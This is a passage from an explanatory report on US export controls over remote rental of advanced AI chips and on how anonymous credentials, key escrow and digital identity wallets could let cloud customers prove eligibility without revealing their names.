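BIS has the strongest case when a supplier is about to ship new chips. It is then regulating the export of a physical object, and export law has long allowed officials to restrict exports because of what the buyer intends to do with the goods. The 2009 advice doesn't contradict this, because the supplier is selling hardware to the data centre, even if the data centre sells a service.

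The case is weaker when the chips are already in Osaka before the data centre finds a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner. The 2018 law defines a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS's argument has some basis in the text, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2009 advice.

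BIS's legal basis is weakest when the Chinese customer was already using the chips before the rule took effect, because nobody exports anything and neither the use nor the user changes. WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition would require these data centres to get a licence. BIS may avoid this problem in practice by threatening "future export restrictions", since it could refuse to let the data centres buy new chips without having to prove that the old rental was illegal.

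BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against it. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The inference isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. Passing the Act would settle much of the argument about new rentals, but not whether earlier ones were lawful.

### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

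The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that some of the earlier rentals were illegal. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) required a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. Many companies thought this applied only if the Chinese company received the chips. BIS now says that the phrase always included chips exported on a Chinese company's behalf, for example if that company paid for them or was their "exclusive or primary" remote user. BIS defines the primary user as one that uses more than half of the data centre's computing.

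A data centre could therefore break the older rule without reaching the new threshold. A Chinese company that used 350 of a data centre's 600 H100s in 2024 was using 58 percent of its computing, but only 5.5 million TPP. Conversely, a data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies is renting them 10 percent of its computing, well below half, but it needs a licence under the new rule because those chips total 15.8 million TPP.

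BIS's interpretation is reasonable for some arrangements. If a Chinese company orders an entire data centre in Malaysia and uses all of it, people would ordinarily say the chips were "for" that company. The 50 percent limit is harder to justify, because nothing in the phrase supports putting the boundary there.

BIS's conduct is the main evidence against its claim that the largest rentals were already illegal. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public how to handle Chinese companies' access to chips through the cloud, and Heim and Egan sent it their scheme that December in response. If the largest rentals were already illegal, it would have been odd not to mention that when asking. The May 2025 guidance also warned about training for weapons and military intelligence, when a warning about any majority rental would have been simpler. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past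 deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that companies had been living under a ban without noticing.

Data centres and their suppliers have to decide what to do before any court rules on this. BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. A company that does so may be admitting to something that was not an offence, but it may face a harsher penalty for keeping quiet if BIS is right.

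### Data centres in allied countries

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says data centres in allied countries may still buy American chips, but warns that the rule could affect their existing customers, their suppliers and the banks that finance them. At $2 per chip-hour, a tenant renting 1,000 H100s pays about $17.5 million a year. If BIS refuses a licence, the data centre has to replace that income, and a bank that relied on the lease may hold a riskier loan.

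Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the data centre plans to do with them, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on illegally. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the rule's summary names only the other five countries. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

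Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. These companies still need a licence if their foreign data centres provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. American ownership may well make smuggling less likely, but the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A Malaysian data centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor receives its chips.

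Heim and Egan had warned that strict American rules would send customers to foreign cloud providers. The 2026 rule addresses part of this problem by regulating access to the chips, whatever the provider's nationality. A Chinese company therefore gains little by moving from an American provider in Japan to a Norwegian one if both use Nvidia hardware, though it could still move to a provider with Chinese chips. Commerce also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Heim and Egan had similarly proposed withholding chips from countries that refused to join their scheme.

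Holland & Knight and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney mention no amendment in their summaries dated 1 and 3 December. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Those comments are due a month before the 90-day period ends, so data centres with large Chinese customers may have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will change either.

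## Proving eligibility without giving a name

The 2026 remote access rule depends on where a customer's headquarters, parent company and owners are. A data centre normally looks this up by company name, so it has to learn who the customer is. Simpler checks also reveal more than they need to. Dan's provider in Ohio needs to know only whether he is a US person, but his driving licence also shows his birthday and home address. In 1985 Chaum proposed that people should be able to prove one such fact and keep the rest private. Cryptographers now call the tool for this an anonymous credential, a signed digital statement that lets its holder prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are.

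### Chaum's window envelopes

Chaum explained the idea with another carbon-lined envelope, this time with a window. Suppose a graduate writes a different random pseudonym for each organisation on one slip of paper. She seals the slip in an envelope whose window shows only the pseudonym she uses with her university. The university stamps a repeating pattern that means "has a degree" across the whole envelope, and the carbon copies it onto every part of the slip. At home she moves the slip to a second envelope, whose window shows the pseudonym she will use with an employer and the part of the stamp beside it. The employer recognises the stamp but can't see the pseudonym that the university saw, so the two can't match their records on her.

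She can also reveal less than the stamp certifies. Someone with a credential for her exact income could prove that it falls within a certain range without revealing the amount.

To stop people from using several pseudonyms with one organisation, Chaum gave each organisation a fixed zone on the slip, with room for one pseudonym. An "is-a-person" organisation would approve only one slip per person, perhaps after comparing a thumbprint with those on file. It would know who had a slip but not what they did with it.

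Being on a sanctions list is an example of what Chaum called a "negative" credential, a fact that people would rather not show. People won't volunteer it, so an organisation needs proof that they aren't on the list. Chaum wanted whoever keeps the list to issue that proof, without being able to link it to the person's other dealings.

### Showing one credential many times

In the early practical schemes, a holder who wanted to show a credential five times without anyone linking the uses needed five signatures from the issuer. In 2001 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, presented the first practical system in which one signature was enough for any number of uses. The holder gives a zero-knowledge proof that she has the signature, which convinces the other party that this is true and reveals nothing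 else. If she showed the signature itself, her uses could be linked because it would look the same each time.

A digital credential is easy to lend. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya tried to discourage this by linking all of a person's credentials, so that lending one would let the borrower use them all.

In the original system, proving one attribute took longer the more attributes the credential contained. Camenisch and Groß largely removed this slowdown in *Efficient Attributes for Anonymous Credentials* for attributes with a limited set of possible values, such as yes or no. Most of what a cloud provider needs to know about eligibility can be expressed as attributes of this kind.

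### A customer called 13

Suppose a drug company in Lisbon wants to rent chips without revealing its name, because competitors could guess its plans from the size of its orders. It goes to an issuer, perhaps a bank or a licensed checking firm. The issuer inspects the company's registration, identifies its owners and checks them against the sanctions lists. It then signs a credential stating that the company passed the sanctions check, that nobody in a listed country controls it, and that the credential expires on 31 March. The credential also contains a secret number that the company chose and the issuer signed without seeing. Each company can have only one credential.

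To open an account with provider A, the company proves that it holds a valid credential and gives a pseudonym calculated from its secret number. A public function turns the provider's name and the month into a starting number. The company raises this to the power of its secret and takes the remainder after division by a prime. If the secret is 7 and the prime is 23, the results might be:

| Provider and month | Starting number | Calculation | Pseudonym |
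|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A, March | 2 | 2⁷ = 128 | 13 |
| Provider A, April | 3 | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 2 |
| Provider B, March | 6 | 6⁷ = 279,936 | 3 |

If the company opens a second account with provider A in March, it will appear as 13 again. If the first account uses 200,000 chip-hours and the second uses 150,000, the provider can add them up to 350,000 without knowing whose they are. The idea of a limit that renews each month comes from *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006), which presents credentials that work only a set number of times in each period.

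The provider has to be sure that the company didn't make up the 13, so the company picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16. The provider replies with a random challenge, say 3. The company multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number, which gives 25. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps when the prime is 23, so the company sends the remainder after dividing 25 by 11, which is 3. The provider checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder after division by 23, and both leave 8. Someone who didn't know the secret could answer only one of the 11 possible challenges.

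With numbers this small, the provider could find the 7 by trying every possibility. Real systems prevent this by using numbers hundreds of digits long, which also makes a lucky answer practically impossible. The company uses the same secret to prove in a similar way that the issuer signed its credential and that the sanctions and control attributes are in order. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's basic design, each side had to raise numbers of this length to a power about 22 times, which was feasible even in 2001.

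This protection depends on the limits of computers, unlike the untraceability of ecash. Someone who learned to recover exponents from large numbers could find the company's secret and work out its pseudonym for every provider and month.

The provider's count restarts each month, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can last most of a year. A provider could instead apply a monthly limit of about 5.8 million chip-hours, a twelfth of what such a run needs. Counting over a longer period would give better totals but would also link more of a customer's history to one pseudonym. The company can hide the change from 13 to 2 only if it finishes its work in March and returns later. If its data and programs stay on the same machines overnight, the provider will know it is the same customer.

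The provider can also learn the company's name in other ways. At $2 per chip-hour, the company owes $700,000 for March. A bank transfer would identify it, and its IP address might too. Chaum's plan included untraceable payments and messages as well as credentials, and a cloud version would need all three. But an untraceable payment of $700,000 would conflict with the identity-check rules that apply to money.

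So few organisations train the largest models that a provider negotiating an order for 10,000 chips could probably guess who the customer was, even if the customer used an anonymous credential. Anonymous credentials therefore give ordinary customers more privacy than they give organisations doing the large training runs that AI researchers most wanted to check.

### Adding up several providers

Provider A knows the company as 13 and provider B knows it as 3, so they can't combine their figures. If the calculation used only the month, the company would have the same pseudonym with every provider, and the providers could find its total use. But they could also compare everything else they knew about the company, and if one provider learned its name, that provider could tell the others.

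A quota would limit the total without linking the accounts. Chaum described a credit agency that gives someone several credentials, each good for $100 of credit at any shop, and can't tell which shops she used. Camenisch and colleagues designed tokens that could limit chip use in the same way. Each customer might receive ten tokens a month, each good for 500,000 chip-hours, and providers would share a list of used tokens. The Lisbon company could use six with provider A and four with provider B, and neither provider would know that the company also used the other.

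This caps the company's use at 5 million chip-hours a month, but nobody learns how much it used in total. A customer who needed more would have to ask, probably by name. The quota would fail if some providers rented out chips without requiring tokens, as foreign ones might.

### When the issuer is wrong

Suppose the Lisbon company secretly belongs to a group in Shenzhen, which pays a Portuguese lawyer to pose as the owner. If the lawyer deceives the issuer, the credential will prove only that the issuer signed a false statement, and every provider that trusts the issuer will accept that statement. With ordinary checks, each provider could independently notice something odd, such as a director who also appears in another customer's file, but the pseudonyms would hide that clue.

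The limit of one credential per company is easy to get around, because registering another company is cheap. Someone with ten companies could get ten secrets and appear to provider A as ten customers. An issuer could tie the secret to the person who controls the company, so that all ten companies would share one pseudonym. But the issuer would then have to find out who that person was, which is also the hardest part of an ordinary identity check.

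A statement that was true when the credential was issued can also become false. If a group in Beijing bought the company on 10 March, the credential would still work until the end of the month unless the issuer could cancel it. Credentials that expired sooner would reduce this problem but require more frequent checks.

### Rules that require a name

In its 2024 proposal, the Department of Commerce asked whether providers should be able to use digital identification, and whether companies had "privacy-protecting or privacy-enhancing technologies" to verify customers' details. It also defined "disassociability" as processing data without linking it to people more than the system needs.

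The Department of Commerce asked about technologies that could verify "this same information", which included the customer's name, so anonymous credentials did not fit its request. A customer identified only by a number, such as 13, would not have satisfied the rule. Cryptography cannot help a customer withhold a name that the law requires a provider to report, so to allow anonymous credentials, Commerce would have had to change what it asked for.

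Americans had more to gain, at least under the text of the regulation, because it didn't require providers to collect their names. Dan could have used a credential that proved only that he was a US person, instead of sending the provider a copy of his passport that it might lose.

The 2026 rule is a better fit for foreign companies, because it depends mainly on where a customer's owners are. But officials might decide that the supplier had learned too little about the data centre's customers from an anonymous proof, and the supplier would then probably need a licence.

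### Names in escrow

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya included an optional way to lift anonymity, like the coins that a judge could trace. The customer encrypts its identity with the public key of a trusted "anonymity revocation manager" and proves that the encrypted identity is genuine. Provider A would store the encrypted identity next to pseudonym 13 but couldn't read it. If someone used the account to attack a hospital, police could take a court order to the manager, who would decrypt the name. A milder version reveals only the customer's pseudonym with the issuer.

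The manager could also open an identity when a customer crossed a compute threshold, such as 5.8 million chip-hours in a month. A dishonest provider might exaggerate usage to find out the customer's name, so the manager would need evidence such as bills the customer had signed. A simpler option, which requires no spare key, would be for the provider to cut off anonymous customers at the threshold unless they identified themselves, as Egan and Heim proposed for customers who hadn't completed a check. Escrow is more useful against people who have already left, such as the hackers who abandoned their rented servers before investigators arrived.

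The main objection is that officials can compel whoever holds the key, and thieves can steal it. A new law could lower the threshold for opening identities, and the manager could then open those that customers had encrypted under the old threshold. A thief who obtained both the key and the provider's files could read every name at once, including those of customers who left years earlier.

Dividing the key makes theft harder. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya noted that several parties could share the manager's role, and Chaum had suggested splitting a person's backup key among trustees. If opening a name required three of five trustees, a thief would have to break into three of them. But a government could compel all five if they were within its jurisdiction. Trustees abroad would be harder to compel, though they might also refuse a justified request. The Clipper chip's two key holders were both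 part of the US government, so dividing the key gave little protection against that government.

Escrow is less safe than keeping no names at all, but it is still safer than an ordinary identity check, in which each provider keeps names it can read and one subpoena or break-in is enough to reveal them. The issuer is another weak point, because it knows which companies asked for credentials even if it can't see where they used them.

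### Personhood credentials

Chaum's idea of an "is-a-person" organisation reappeared in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford. They worried that AI systems would soon be able to run huge numbers of convincing fake accounts, so they proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a human being. An issuer would give at most one to each eligible person, such as anyone with a tax number. The holder would have a different pseudonym with each service, and nobody could link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer worked together.

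Adler and colleagues rely on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. They recommend letting people choose between issuers, which would help someone who doesn't trust her own government. Having a choice would also let one person collect a few credentials, though not thousands.

A personhood credential could be useful for renting cheap servers. If a provider banned a hacker, he couldn't sign up again under a new name without buying or stealing someone else's credential, because his own would produce the same pseudonym. The journalist in Minsk could keep her server without giving her name, if she had an issuer she trusted. But the provider couldn't learn from the credential whether a customer was foreign, and a company couldn't hold one, because Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being.

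They did not endorse a particular design, but cited British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's planned wallet as related projects. Estonia's identity card also uses cryptography, but it isn't meant to hide which cardholder is acting.

### The European wallet in 2026

The European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for identity documents and certificates, is the largest of these projects. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), every EU country must offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026. Some private companies must accept it a year later. People and companies can both have wallets, but nobody has to use one. The holder can show only part of a document, for instance to prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth.

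The first wallets don't use anonymous credentials. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) explains that these wallets use ordinary digital signatures, each of which is unique. Two services that receive the same signed document can compare signatures and recognise the user, even if she gave neither her name. Issuers therefore supply batches of single-use credentials, each with a different signature. This stops honest services from matching users by accident, but a dishonest issuer could still connect the signatures. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that a study for Germany's national consumer federation warned of tracking by services that pool their data.

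EU law requires the wallet to enable techniques that make users unlinkable when a service doesn't need to identify them, and practical techniques have existed for about 25 years. Bormann and Lehmann give two reasons for the delay in adopting them. The wallet may use only standardised cryptography, and for the most sensitive documents the cryptography must be on an officially approved list. The wallet must also keep the user's key in secure hardware, which supports only an older signature method. They describe two ways around the hardware problem that were under consideration for a second version of the wallet. By their rough estimate, either would take about 0.4 seconds per proof, compared with 0.01 seconds for the simplest design on hardware that supported it. Moro, in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, also argues that existing technology and institutions hold anonymous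 credentials back, and that indifference to privacy doesn't fully explain their low adoption.

Even the basic wallets were late. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they were ready to launch by the deadline. Six countries had trial versions, and Bulgaria admitted that it would miss the date. In September, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* had instead named Italy, France and Finland as the leaders, and said Sweden's wallet was not expected before 2028. Germany planned to launch on 2 January 2027, at first without pseudonymous logins. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported a few weeks before the deadline that the European Commission had not yet listed any national wallet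 as certified, and that one industry expert thought the formal requirements might take until late 2027.

An American cloud provider might not be able to use the wallet. According to Biometric Update, a company can't sign up to receive wallet data unless it is registered in an EU country, even if it has customers in the EU. For providers that can sign up, the privacy benefit will depend on what the law requires them to ask. Bormann and Lehmann expect anonymous credentials to make the most difference in age checks, and give opening a bank account as an example of full identity disclosure. If governments copy the bank rules for cloud computing, the wallet could make a customer's name quicker to check and harder to fake, but the provider would still receive it.
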